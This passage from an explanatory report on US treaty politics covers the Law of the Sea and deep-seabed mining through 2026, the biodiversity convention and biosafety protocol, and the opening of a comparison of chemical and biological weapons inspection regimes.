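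In December 2012, 38 senators voted against the UN disabilities convention, which, unlike the Law of the Sea, had no mining authority or royalties. By then many Republicans were ready to reject a UN treaty on almost any subject, so a campaign against the Law of the Sea may have been unnecessary. The campaign probably mattered more between 2004 and 2007, when the Foreign Relations Committee still strongly favoured the treaty and a majority leader had to decide whether a long fight was worth it.

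### Sovereignty, royalties and the freedom to mine

Groves told the committee that he and other sceptics put American sovereignty above "narrow commercial interests". One of their main objections was to the convention's courts, whose judgments would be final. Opponents expected other countries to use the pollution articles to sue the United States over climate change. The State Department answered that nobody had brought such a case in the convention's 18 years in force, and that the convention didn't oblige its parties to follow other environmental treaties. In May 2024 the convention's tribunal gave the opponents' concern some support when it advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which parties must act to reduce, though the opinion isn't binding.

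Military activities raised a similar problem. A country can exclude them from the courts' jurisdiction, and the committee proposed to declare that each country alone decides which activities are military. DeMint and Vitter objected that the treaty contains no such rule and that a tribunal might decide for itself. The State Department replied that the United States would treat such a ruling as invalid, which seems to concede that a tribunal could make one.

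The argument about royalties concerned oil and gas more than seabed mining. A country that drills on its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must make payments through the International Seabed Authority, which distributes them to other parties to the treaty. The country owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it owes 1 percent of the value of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until the twelfth year, after which it remains at 7 percent.

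Groves pointed out that Washington charged most companies drilling there a royalty of only 12.5 percent. On a field producing $1 billion of oil a year, the Treasury would collect $125 million, and from the twelfth year it would have to pass on $70 million, more than half. Supporters preferred to say, also correctly, that Americans would keep at least 93 percent of the value of the oil. Over the field's first 12 years, the payments would total $280 million, or about 19 percent of the $1.5 billion in royalties.

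Opponents added that the money might go to governments such as Cuba's or Sudan's. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton replied that the United States would have a permanent veto over the distribution, because the Authority's Council must agree on it by consensus. A veto could keep money from Cuba but wouldn't return it to the Treasury. The supporters' stronger answer was that oil companies wouldn't spend billions so far from shore unless other countries recognised American rights there, and without that investment a 12.5 percent share would yield nothing. Groves countered that companies had been leasing such areas in the Gulf of Mexico since 2001. The State Department confirmed the leases but said nobody had drilled on them.

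In *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, Groves (2012) argued that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. This has since become the most important claim about mining itself. His reasoning was that countries that sign a treaty can limit their own rights but not those of a country that stays out. The 1980 Act already allowed American companies to mine, and between 1982 and 1991 the United States had agreed with most of the other countries interested in the same part of the Pacific to respect one another's claims.

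Supporters mostly didn't deny that an American company could collect nodules but, like the consortia of the 1980s, they said it would need secure title to a site before it invested. Clinton argued that only the convention could provide a title other countries would accept. Groves replied that no other country had claimed the sites the United States still licensed, which is fair evidence that the agreements worked. But nobody was about to mine those sites, so no one had much reason to contest them.

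The supporters' other main argument about mining was that the United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Council. No other country has one, and the seat stays empty as long as the United States is outside. Groves thought the seat was of little use, since the United States would have one vote and two thirds of the Council could reject an American company's application. But a rejection also needs a majority in each of the Council's chambers. Bellinger overstated the seat's power when he spoke of American "veto authority" over the Authority's activities, because the United States would need allies to block decisions on many questions.

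The Navy's case for the treaty was about navigation rights. Clinton argued that American warships should hold those rights under a treaty rather than rely on customary law, which is based on what states do and can change. Groves answered that the Navy had managed without the treaty for more than 230 years. He added that General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had admitted that staying out wouldn't compromise the country's ability to project force. Reagan had ordered the government in 1983 to follow most of the convention anyway, so the Navy could operate without Senate approval of the treaty.

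### Were the opponents a technology lobby?

Lockheed Martin supported the treaty in 2012. It was the only American company with active seabed mining claims and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over 40 years, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. ratification of UNCLOS key to development of deep seabed mining industry*. Its chief executive, Robert Stevens, wrote to Kerry that the billions of dollars still needed "must be predicated upon clear legal rights" under the convention. Lockheed also joined the American Sovereignty Campaign, which lobbied for the treaty, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. corporations will not pursue deep seabed mining without legal framework*.

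The other mining consortia of the 1980s had left the business by 2012. Kennecott's concluded in 1992 that further investment in nodules had "no justification". Ocean Mining Associates gave up its American licence in 1997, and Ocean Management Incorporated did the same in 1999. Groves found that the last two had complained to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, that the 1994 changes weren't enough to attract private investment. Some miners' views therefore supported the opponents of 2012, but those miners had given up their licences more than a decade earlier.

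Lockheed's support for the treaty doesn't prove that US absence from it was the only obstacle to the company's mining plans. When Lockheed asked NOAA to extend its licences, it said work at sea depended on better market conditions as well as secure title. It could also pursue exploration without Senate approval through its British subsidiary. The United Kingdom sponsored the subsidiary, and the Authority's Council approved its exploration licence in July 2012.

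The opponents looked for business allies. The Coalition to Preserve American Sovereignty presented the heads of four small oil and exploration firms as "leaders of the U.S. energy sector" and asked Kerry to let critics like them testify. But the American Petroleum Institute, ExxonMobil and Shell all supported the treaty, and the small firms seem unlikely to have outweighed them. The campaign's leaders came from think tanks and conservative groups, and they talked far more about courts, taxes and the United Nations than about seabed nodules.

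The opposition was a sovereignty movement whose objections predated the 1994 changes. DeMint and Vitter quoted Reagan's diary entry for June 29, 1982, which records a decision not to sign the treaty "even without seabed mining provisions". No rewriting of Part XI, which contains those provisions, could have satisfied opponents who shared that view. The entry is evidence against the claim that the 1994 Agreement gave Reagan what he wanted, although in January 1982 he had promised to support ratification if governments fixed the mining provisions. George Shultz, his later secretary of state, came to favour joining.

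The treaty's text explains the outcome poorly, because the wording stayed the same from 1994 to 2012 while known opposition grew from none of the committee's members to 34 senators. The simple claim that larger interests decide is little better, because the armed forces, the main business lobbies, the trade unions and the environmental groups all supported the treaty and lost. Only a weaker version fits, which is that these groups didn't want the treaty enough to make a majority leader spend weeks on it. The opponents were organised and cared a great deal, but their advantage depended on the rules, which allowed either a reluctant majority leader or a third of the Senate to block the treaty. Between 2004 and 2012, the opponents first had a reluctant majority leader and later had a third of the Senate.

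### The Metals Company turns to the 1980 Act

In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, took up the argument that Groves had made against Lockheed's wishes. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority still had no rules for commercial mining, so in March the company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to NOAA under the 1980 Act instead. On April 24 President Trump signed an executive order that told the government to speed up licences and permits under the Act, and the company applied within days.

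The company had lobbied in Washington for years, presenting nodules as a way to depend less on China for metals. The timing is consistent with the company having influenced Trump's decision, but the administration already wanted to increase American mineral production, and Trump had signed a broader order to do so a week before the company's announcement. The company probably offered the White House a project that suited an existing policy. It did not need to persuade the Senate, because the Act was already law and the United States had never joined the convention. If the Senate had approved the treaty in 2004 or 2012, an American permit to mine outside the Authority's system would have violated the treaty.

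NOAA has moved the application forward quickly. TMC USA applied for an exploration licence and a mining permit in a single application in 2026, and NOAA published it in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). NOAA also certified the exploration part, a step that comes before a licence. Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals has received a finding of "substantial compliance", an earlier stage of the process, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

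On September 30, 2026, the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA over the certification. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that the agency broke the Act's rules on public participation by releasing neither the studies of environmental effects nor information on whether the company qualified. The suit is about procedure, so a win might delay a licence without settling whether the United States may issue one.

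The company said on November 9 that it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). No decision had appeared by December 5.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in response to the 2025 order that no state may mine the international seabed on its own outside the convention. China's foreign ministry said the order violated international law. That July the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical commission to look into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, which put the Metals Company's existing contracts in question. More than 35 countries had by then called for a ban, moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining. Greenpeace, one of the industry's main opponents, reported in *The Metals Company CEO claims destructive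 industry is only "picking up rocks"* (2026) that Gerard Barron, the company's chief executive, dismissed such calls as "virtue signaling" in September 2026.

The legal disagreement is over whether the common heritage principle binds a country that never joined the convention. Groves argued that even if the principle had become customary law, it couldn't bind a state that had always rejected the treaty's mining rules. The United States rejected those rules, but it voted in 1970 for the declaration that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind. Other governments can argue that it accepted the principle and objected only to how Part XI applied it.

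The United States controls the minerals of its own continental shelf under domestic law and needs no permission from the Authority to lease them. In August 2026 the government was planning to auction leases near the Northern Mariana Islands (Tomesco, 2026, *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*). In November it awarded its first deep-sea mining exploration leases. A private company had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres of federal waters, about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Environmental groups also object to these leases, but the leases don't test the claim that anyone may mine the high seas.

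A permit for the Metals Company would test it, along with the older claim that no one will finance a mine without title under the treaty. Shareholders seem hopeful, since the company's stock rose 13 percent on the morning it announced when it expected a decision. A mine would require far more money, and other countries could still refuse to recognise the company's right to the site.

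## Who shaped the biosafety protocol, and who kept the United States outside it?

Like Lockheed with the Law of the Sea, the American biotechnology industry ended up supporting a treaty that the Senate never approved, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The industry had encouraged President George H. W. Bush to reject the Convention, but by 1994 it wanted the Senate to approve it. Senate Republicans held it up anyway, with help from ranchers, farm groups and property-rights activists. This also kept the United States out of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the 2000 treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, because only parties to the Convention can join its protocols. Biotechnology companies had more influence on the protocol's text, mainly through the governments of countries that exported modified crops, but they lost on some of the points they cared about most.

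### The industry's objections in 1992

The Convention aims to conserve the variety of living things, ensure that people use it sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. The last aim caused most of the trouble. Drug and seed companies in rich countries made products from plants and microbes found in poor countries, which usually got nothing in return. *Biodiversity Since Rio* (Raustiala and Victor, 1996) quotes a delegate from a developing country who summed up the bargain as "We have the biodiversity, they have the technology."

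Under Article 16 of the Convention, governments are to provide or ease access to relevant technology, and developing countries should get it on "fair and most favourable terms". Those terms must be consistent with adequate protection of patents, but governments should also make sure that patents don't run counter to the Convention's aims. A company could read this as protecting its patents or as giving governments an excuse to override them.

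The two main American biotechnology associations wrote to Bush in May 1992, asking that the sections on biotechnology be removed or that the United States stay out of the treaty. Richard Godown, who headed one of them, told BioWorld, a trade publication, that "most favorable terms" could mean handing over technology for nothing. The other association gave the example of an ancient South American relative of corn that might contain genes for disease resistance. An American breeder who put those genes into modern corn might have to give up some rights to the result. Both associations preferred private deals. Merck had already made one with a Costa Rican institute, paying about $1.1 million and a share of any royalties for access to chemical extracts.

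Bush refused to sign in June, and BioWorld considered possible damage to industry the leading reason. But the administration's opposition predated the letters. In April the press had obtained a memo in which Vice President Dan Quayle's competitiveness council advised against signing without fundamental changes. Raustiala and Victor write that conservatives in the government also doubted how serious species loss was and feared that the treaty would affect environmental policy at home. The companies may have lobbied privately before April, but the administration they were lobbying was already inclined to agree with them.

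The industry wasn't unanimous either. Genentech's chief executive, Kirk Raab, praised Bush's "courageous stand", but about 70 of the company's employees wrote to Bush calling the refusal shortsighted, according to Down To Earth's *Biotech dispute* (1992).

### How the companies changed sides

During the winter of 1992–93, Merck, Genentech, Shaman Pharmaceuticals and three environmental organisations agreed on an interpretation of the Convention. Merck's chief executive later said that Merck had brought the group together, but Down To Earth's *US version of biodiversity pact raises fears* reported that Greenpeace said Vice President Al Gore's staff had set it up. By April 1993 Genentech was urging President Clinton to sign the Convention, according to BioCentury's *Genentech switches on biodiversity pact* (1993).

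Clinton signed on June 4, but the industry was worried because he didn't attach the interpretation. The two associations had merged by then into the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), whose president complained to Gore that poorer countries could still take companies' intellectual property. The head of the US patent office assured BioWorld reporter Holzman that "There is going to be an interpretive statement."

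Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate that November with seven proposed understandings, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1993). The most important for the companies defined "fair and most favourable terms" as terms that everyone in the transaction had accepted voluntarily. Under another, no government could use the article on biotechnology research to change existing contracts with American companies or institutions. Three dealt with money, one with warships and one with a general principle of environmental law. The Convention forbids reservations, so the United States could only state how it read the text.

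Other countries noticed how much the interpretation favoured companies. The Third World Network, a Malaysia-based group, said the interpretation would "hijack the convention for the benefit of industry", according to Down To Earth's *US biodiversity statement creates uproar* (1993). But it satisfied the industry without any change to the treaty, which suggests that the industry's objections had been sincere.

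BIO's support still came with conditions. In a March 1994 letter, it asked the Senate for an assurance that the United States would withdraw if other parties interpreted the Convention as allowing weaker patent protection than the new world trade rules. It also wanted the government to oppose any protocol on the safety of modified organisms. In a June letter, it "strongly" supported quick approval, because the parties would soon discuss such a protocol and the United States could resist it better as a member. Pell (1994) put both letters into the Congressional Record in *Convention on Biological Diversity*. The Foreign Relations Committee, which Claiborne Pell chaired, also produced a resolution, U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 239* (1994), on the conditions under which the United States would remain a party.

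### How the Convention failed without a vote

The committee heard no witness testify against the Convention and approved it on June 29, 1994, by 16 votes to 3. Five Republicans joined the Democrats in voting for it, and Jesse Helms, Larry Pressler and Paul Coverdell voted no.

On August 5, a few days before the planned floor vote, Republican leader Bob Dole and 34 other Republicans wrote to majority leader George Mitchell to ask for a delay. They said they would not accept any limit on debate otherwise. Hank Brown, who had voted for the Convention in committee, was among them. They asked 11 questions in the letter, including whether a clause on eradicating "alien species" could affect livestock and whether the Convention would influence the Endangered Species Act. Only one question was about patents or technology, and only one was about biosafety.

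The State Department answered all 11 within three days. It said that cattle counted as domesticated rather than alien, that the Convention required no change in American law, and that no other country could force the United States into binding arbitration. Officials also met the National Cattlemen's Association and the American Farm Bureau Federation, and three cabinet secretaries sent Mitchell a memorandum on their concerns.

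Democrats held 56 seats, so they needed at least 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes, and only nine had not signed the letter. Even if all nine had joined every Democrat, the Convention would have been two votes short. The signers had asked for a delay rather than promised to vote no, and Brown at least might have voted yes, but Mitchell couldn't count on winning.

The timing also helped the opponents. The United States had to ratify by August 30 to take part as a full member in the parties' first conference, which began in late November. After that date, it could attend only as an observer whatever the Senate did, and opponents could argue for waiting to see what the conference decided. Republicans were also delaying much other Senate business before the midterm elections. High Country News (1994) described a month of filibusters, in which a bill to raise the fees paid by businesses in national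 parks died even though 90 senators had voted for it in March. Pell said the Senate was dealing with up to five motions to end debate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Diversity Treaty* (1995) reports that several interest groups dropped their objections after reading the administration's answers, but too late for the Senate to take up the Convention. The November elections then put Helms in charge of the committee that handled both this treaty and the Law of the Sea, and the Senate has still not approved the Convention. It has 196 parties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A House resolution introduced in 2025 again urged the United States to join (BillTrack50, 2025).

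### Did a map stop the Convention?

Some property-rights activists tell a more dramatic story, centered on Henry Lamb of the Environmental Conservation Organization, Tom McDonnell of the American Sheep Industry Association and Michael Coffman, an activist in Maine. The fullest version is Sovereignty International's *How the Convention on Biodiversity was defeated* (1998), which comes from the activists' own side.

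It says that Mitchell had scheduled a vote for 4 p.m. on September 30. Coffman drew coloured maps of what the Convention would supposedly do to the northeastern states, including Mitchell's state of Maine, and sent them overnight to Washington, where Senate staff enlarged them into four-by-six-foot posters. That morning, one of Coffman's colleagues, who had once worked on a Mitchell campaign, called Mitchell's office. About an hour before the debate, the office called back to say that Mitchell would withdraw the treaty.

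Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas did mention the maps that day, when she warned that the government might have to condemn private land for "wildlife highways". But she gave them only one sentence, in which she said she didn't know whether they were accurate (Hutchison 1994, in *Opposing Consideration of the Convention on Bio-Diversity*). None of the five colleagues whose statements appear with hers mentions them. Hutchison also spoke as though the Convention might come up at any time before the Senate adjourned, which is odd if a vote had been set for that afternoon.

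Other records suggest that Mitchell did not give up on September 30. On October 4, Pell thanked him for his "ongoing efforts to try to move the convention" and hoped that the Senate would still act. The treaty was also still on the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1994) for December 1. Mitchell may have cancelled a particular vote after the telephone call, but 35 Republicans had already threatened unlimited debate eight weeks before the maps arrived.

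The maps didn't show anything the Convention required. Metabunk's *Explained* traces a national version to the Wildlands Project, a proposal by American conservationists for large reserves joined by corridors. Under the Convention, countries are to set up protected areas "as far as possible and as appropriate", with no targets. Hutchison attributed a passage on connecting habitats to a "draft protocol", but it seems to have come from the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review with no binding force. Other senators feared that the November conference would adopt hundreds of pages of protocols, but it dealt mostly with organisational matters.

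The activists have a better claim to influence for their work in July and August. McDonnell's association represented an established industry and had opposed such a treaty since before the Rio summit. In late July it produced a 100-page analysis, and on August 4 about 50 Senate staff members attended a briefing on it, along with people from the Farm Bureau and the Cattlemen's Association. The activists sent faxes through a network of 4,400 organisations and individuals, and Dole's letter went out the next day. In September, Conrad Burns of Montana cited a letter from 293 groups that Lamb had organised, and two other senators cited a legal review that the activists had circulated.

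Even so, the questions in Dole's letter about money and voting resemble the objections that Helms and two colleagues had already made in the committee's report. The New York Times thought Helms had started the opposition. The questions about livestock and endangered species reflect the interests of ranchers, who had far more influence in the western states than Lamb's organisation did. In November, Down To Earth's *Bio-treaty ratification blocked* (1994) still named the Cattlemen's Association as the Republicans' backer.

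Agriculture was divided. The National Farmers Union, with 253,000 members, wanted approval, as did the seed trade, the American Corn Growers Association and Archer Daniels Midland, one of the largest grain companies. They pointed out that American crops depended on foreign plants for new genes, such as the resistance genes from Mexico that helped end the 1970 corn blight. The opponents beat the biotechnology and drug industries, much of agribusiness and the environmental groups, with the help of a rule that let 34 senators block approval and a calendar that favored delay. The activists probably helped turn Helms's three votes into 35 signatures, though the maps came too late to matter much.

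### Why there was a biosafety protocol at all

The Convention required the parties only to consider whether they needed a protocol on trade in modified organisms. This requirement grew out of a late proposal by Malaysia. The United States thought no protocol was warranted. Many developing countries had no laws on modified crops and wanted the right to refuse them.

In November 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate a binding protocol. Raustiala and Victor thought this was a mistake because they considered modified organisms a minor threat to biodiversity. The Global Biodiversity Assessment devoted nine of its 1,016 pages to these organisms. The industry preferred voluntary guidelines whose drafting Britain and the Netherlands had led, and which Argentina had already adopted. Raustiala and Victor predicted that resistance would make a protocol more likely, because developing countries could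 see that they had found something to bargain with.

BIO had warned in 1994 that this would happen if the United States stayed out. As a party, the United States could have objected to the decision, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the talks. Canada and Australia were parties with similar interests, and they let the talks begin. Still, as the magazine Resources noted, the largest exporter of modified crops was outside the Convention while other countries negotiated the rules for trading them.

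### How the protocol works

The protocol applies to living modified organisms, meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Seeds and whole grain count, but flour and oil do not, because they are no longer alive. The protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, covers the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

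Suppose a company wants to sell a new genetically modified maize seed in Kenya. The company or its government must first notify the Kenyan authorities in writing and supply information about the risks. Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. The company can't treat a missing reply as consent. Kenya must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it can make the exporter carry out the assessment and pay for it.

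A shipload of the same maize for animal feed follows a lighter procedure, although a farmer could plant some of it. When a country approves a modified crop for its own market, and the crop may be exported as food, feed or raw material for processing, it must inform the other countries within 15 days through an online clearing house. Each importing country then decides under its own law whether to accept the crop. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will decide within 270 days, after a risk assessment. Exporters therefore don't have to notify every new buyer separately, though importing countries can still refuse the crop. Most of the trade in modified organisms was in bulk commodities, so the lighter procedure mattered a great deal to grain exporters.

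The protocol does not cover medicines for people if another international agreement or organisation deals with them. This exemption removed most of the drug industry's reasons to oppose the protocol.

### From the collapse in Cartagena to the deal in Montreal

Governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the protocol's text. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, all agricultural exporters, negotiated together as the Miami Group. The meeting worked by consensus, so the other five members could block a decision, but the United States formally could not because it was only an observer. On the last night the European Union offered a compromise that the other groups were willing to accept. The Miami Group refused it and the talks collapsed.

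Eleven months later, on January 29, 2000, the same governments adopted the protocol in Montreal. They settled the main disputes as follows:

| Issue | What the Miami Group wanted | What its opponents wanted | Protocol of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk commodities | No import procedure under the protocol. | Advance consent for these too, in the case of most developing countries. | The lighter procedure, based on shared information and each importer's own law. |
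| Labelling of commodities | No special documents. | Papers that identify the modified organisms in each cargo. | Papers saying that a cargo "may contain" them, with details to follow later. |
| Precaution | At most a general reference. | A clear right to refuse imports when the science is uncertain. | The right appears in the rules for both seeds and commodities. |
| Trade law | A clause preserving rights under existing trade agreements. | No such clause. | Statements in the preamble that each side can cite. |

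Under the precaution clauses, a country may restrict an import even when the extent of possible harm is scientifically uncertain. World trade rules also allow temporary restrictions when evidence is insufficient, but they require the government to look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The protocol imposes no such duty, but an exporting country can ask for a review if circumstances change or new scientific information appears, and the importer must answer within 90 days.

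The negotiators did not settle how the protocol relates to trade law. One line of the preamble says that the protocol doesn't change anyone's rights and duties under existing agreements, and the next says that this isn't meant to make the protocol subordinate to them. The United States, Canada and Argentina later challenged Europe's delays in approving modified crops at the World Trade Organization. In 2006, a panel there decided that it did not have to take the protocol into account because the three countries were not parties to it, which gave the exporters a legal advantage in staying out.

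The last major issue in Montreal was the phrase "may contain" in shipping papers, which let traders go on mixing modified and ordinary grain without testing each cargo. In 2006 the parties tightened the rule by requiring papers to say that a cargo "contains" modified organisms when the exporter knows which ones are in it. An exporter who has not kept modified organisms separate can still write "may contain".

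### Why the exporters gave way

The Global Industry Coalition, led by Canada's biotechnology association, represented the companies at the talks. It claimed to speak for more than 2,200 firms in over 130 countries, although only a handful of companies sold most of the modified seed. It had not become less active between the two meetings, so a change in its lobbying can't explain why the Miami Group shifted its position.

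Meanwhile, European shoppers had become a much bigger problem for exporters. Supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands, and American maize exports to Europe had almost stopped. In June 1999 five European governments said they would block new approvals of modified crops until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. That September Archer Daniels Midland, which had supported the Convention in 1994 partly to limit such rules, asked its suppliers to keep modified and ordinary crops apart. If the largest buyers were going to demand separation anyway, a treaty that required only the words "may contain" would cost exporters little.

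Shoppers had an effect without organising, even though Olson's theory would predict that millions of them would lose to a few seed companies. Each shopper could get what they wanted at once by buying a different loaf. Supermarkets, which were few and well organised, could see the change in their sales. Environmental groups also mattered, since their campaign had done much to create shoppers' suspicion. Falkner's argument that splits within business make regulation easier fits this case well, because drug companies had their exemption, retailers wanted to reassure customers, and grain traders wanted predictable rules more than they wanted to defend seed developers.

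The failure of the World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Seattle in December 1999 probably also helped. The United States and Canada had wanted the WTO to take up trade in biotechnology, where the exporters' legal position was stronger. After Seattle, this was unlikely to happen soon. Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister who presided over the biosafety talks, had also changed how the groups met, so that a few spokespeople negotiated around one table in front of the other delegates. This made it easier to see who was holding up an agreement, although it wouldn't have produced one if the exporters had preferred no deal.

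Developing countries had put biosafety on the agenda, and most of them negotiated as one group under the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher. They won advance consent for seeds but not for commodities. The group was large, but Europe's support for precaution helped it win more than it could have alone, because exporters were losing the European market.

The biotechnology companies got only part of what they wanted. BIO's letter of March 1994 lists the American industry's aims before the talks began. The industry wanted no protocol, and it lost. It wanted governments to regulate products rather than the process used to make them, but the protocol applies to organisms because of how they were made. It asked for decisions based on science, and the protocol requires risk assessments but also lets countries refuse imports when the science is uncertain. The concessions on bulk grain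 were more valuable, but they served farmers and traders at least as much as seed companies, and the Miami Group's governments had reason to demand them without any lobbying. Clapp's comparison with the treaty on toxic chemicals helps explain why the companies fought so hard over the protocol, since modified seeds were the business they expected to grow.

The protocol took effect in September 2003. The United States couldn't join without first joining the Convention, but the ranchers and activists of 1994 may have made little difference to this outcome, because the United States would most likely have stayed out of the protocol even as a party to the Convention. Canada, Australia and Argentina belonged to the Convention and were free to join the protocol, but two decades later they still hadn't. Uruguay, which joined in 2011, was the only member of the Miami Group to do so. American exporters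 still can't ignore the protocol, because member countries apply their import rules to cargoes from non-members.

### Who pays for damage?

The negotiators in Montreal could not agree on who should pay if a modified organism caused harm, so the protocol left the question for the parties to work on later. The companies had also resisted liability for years. In 1994 the American Seed Trade Association asked the Senate to oppose any system of liability for "perceived past wrongs" to a country's genetic resources.

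Many developing countries wanted binding international rules that would let victims sue for compensation. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in October 2010 and in force since March 2018, instead requires governments to make sure that someone deals with significant damage to biodiversity, including any risks to human health. The authorities identify the operator, who may be the developer, the exporter, the importer or anyone else in control of the organism under national law. They can order the operator to contain or repair the damage, or do the work themselves and try to recover the cost. Each country's own law largely determines whether an injured person can sue. The supplementary protocol creates no international fund and does not require companies to carry insurance, though a country may.

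In 2008, while those talks were going on, BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta proposed a contract of their own, the Compact, under which each company would repair or pay for damage to biodiversity caused by its modified organisms. A government that believes it has suffered such damage can take the company to binding arbitration, but it must prove that the company's organism caused the damage.

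Like the voluntary guidelines of the 1990s, the Compact gave governments a reason to think a stricter treaty was unnecessary. The guidelines hadn't prevented the protocol. The Compact may have been more effective, since the 2010 treaty contains no international right to sue, but exporting countries and some importers opposed such a right for their own reasons. The Compact gave governments a claim against large companies that they might not otherwise have had, but only governments can use it, and only for damage to biodiversity. A farmer who loses an organic crop's premium because modified pollen drifted in from a neighboring farm would have to sue under domestic law, if it allowed such a claim.

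## Why did inspections pass for chemical weapons and fail for biological weapons?

While drug and biotechnology companies were fighting over the biosafety protocol, governments were also negotiating inspections of those companies' plants to enforce the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Chemical companies had recently helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for the treaty, which the US Senate approved in 1997. The drug industry opposed routine visits, and in 2001 the United States rejected the protocol that would have introduced them. Industry support probably mattered a great deal in 1997, but the drug companies' objections seem to have counted for less in 2001 than the American government's own reasons for rejecting the biological weapons protocol.

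Neither industry was small. American chemical companies shipped $292 billion of products in 1991 and employed about 846,000 people. The comparison therefore can't show whether a small group can beat a large one, but it can test whether an industry's position affects a treaty. The two cases are fairly well matched for that purpose, because the two sets of inspections came up within a few years of each other and were subject to the same two-thirds rule in the Senate.

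### Declarations, inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. To check that members comply, inspectors have to visit ordinary factories, because nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be converted into mustard agent in one chemical step, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress.

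Companies must declare each year what they have made, and in some cases what they have processed, used or traded. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and the ingredients closest to them, which have little or no commercial use. The other rules matter more to ordinary companies:

| Chemicals | Declare above (a year) | Inspections possible above (a year) | Notice | Longest inspection |
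|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 ingredients, with some commercial use | 1 metric ton | 10 metric tons | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, with large commercial use | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A company that makes 15 metric tons of thiodiglycol a year, for example, has to declare it and can expect inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague at two days' notice. They may stay for four days and can make at most two routine inspections of the site a year.

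A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. In the treaty's first 25 years, no government asked for a challenge inspection.

Companies worried most about trade secrets, since inspectors might come from countries with competing firms. The treaty protects these secrets mainly through managed access, which lets inspectors check for weapons work without seeing everything at a site. The inspectors first negotiate with the host government over which places they will enter and what they will do there. Staff may cover equipment, put away papers or log off computers. If the government keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions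 another way, perhaps by showing them records of what went in and out.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought this could work if companies prepared carefully. It also pointed out that industrial spies had many other methods, so inspections might only slightly increase the risk of spying.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

American chemical companies had not always favoured arms control. After the First World War, a part of the industry that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The United States didn't ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam had persuaded the main companies that military work was bad for their reputations.

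The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected better rules if they helped write them than if they waited for diplomats. Executives from ten large companies later formed a working group that met government officials regularly. After a conference in Canberra in 1989, trade associations from several countries began jointly advising the negotiators in Geneva.

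In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft focused on plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of any plant that could make weapons agents or their ingredients, as long as the rules protected business secrets. This would have spread the burden to their foreign competitors and made it harder to hide weapons work in an ordinary plant.

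The American government liked the idea at first, but its negotiators narrowed the proposal after the government realised that it would expose some sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, but that protecting national security secrets had been "a much greater problem" in the talks. Government secrecy was thus already a bigger obstacle than industry before anyone drafted the biological protocol.

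### The Senate vote of 1997

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. Opponents were already organised by the following summer, when *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) called it "a bad deal for America". Supporters cancelled a vote in September 1996 after Bob Dole, by then the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. Jesse Helms, who also opposed it, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

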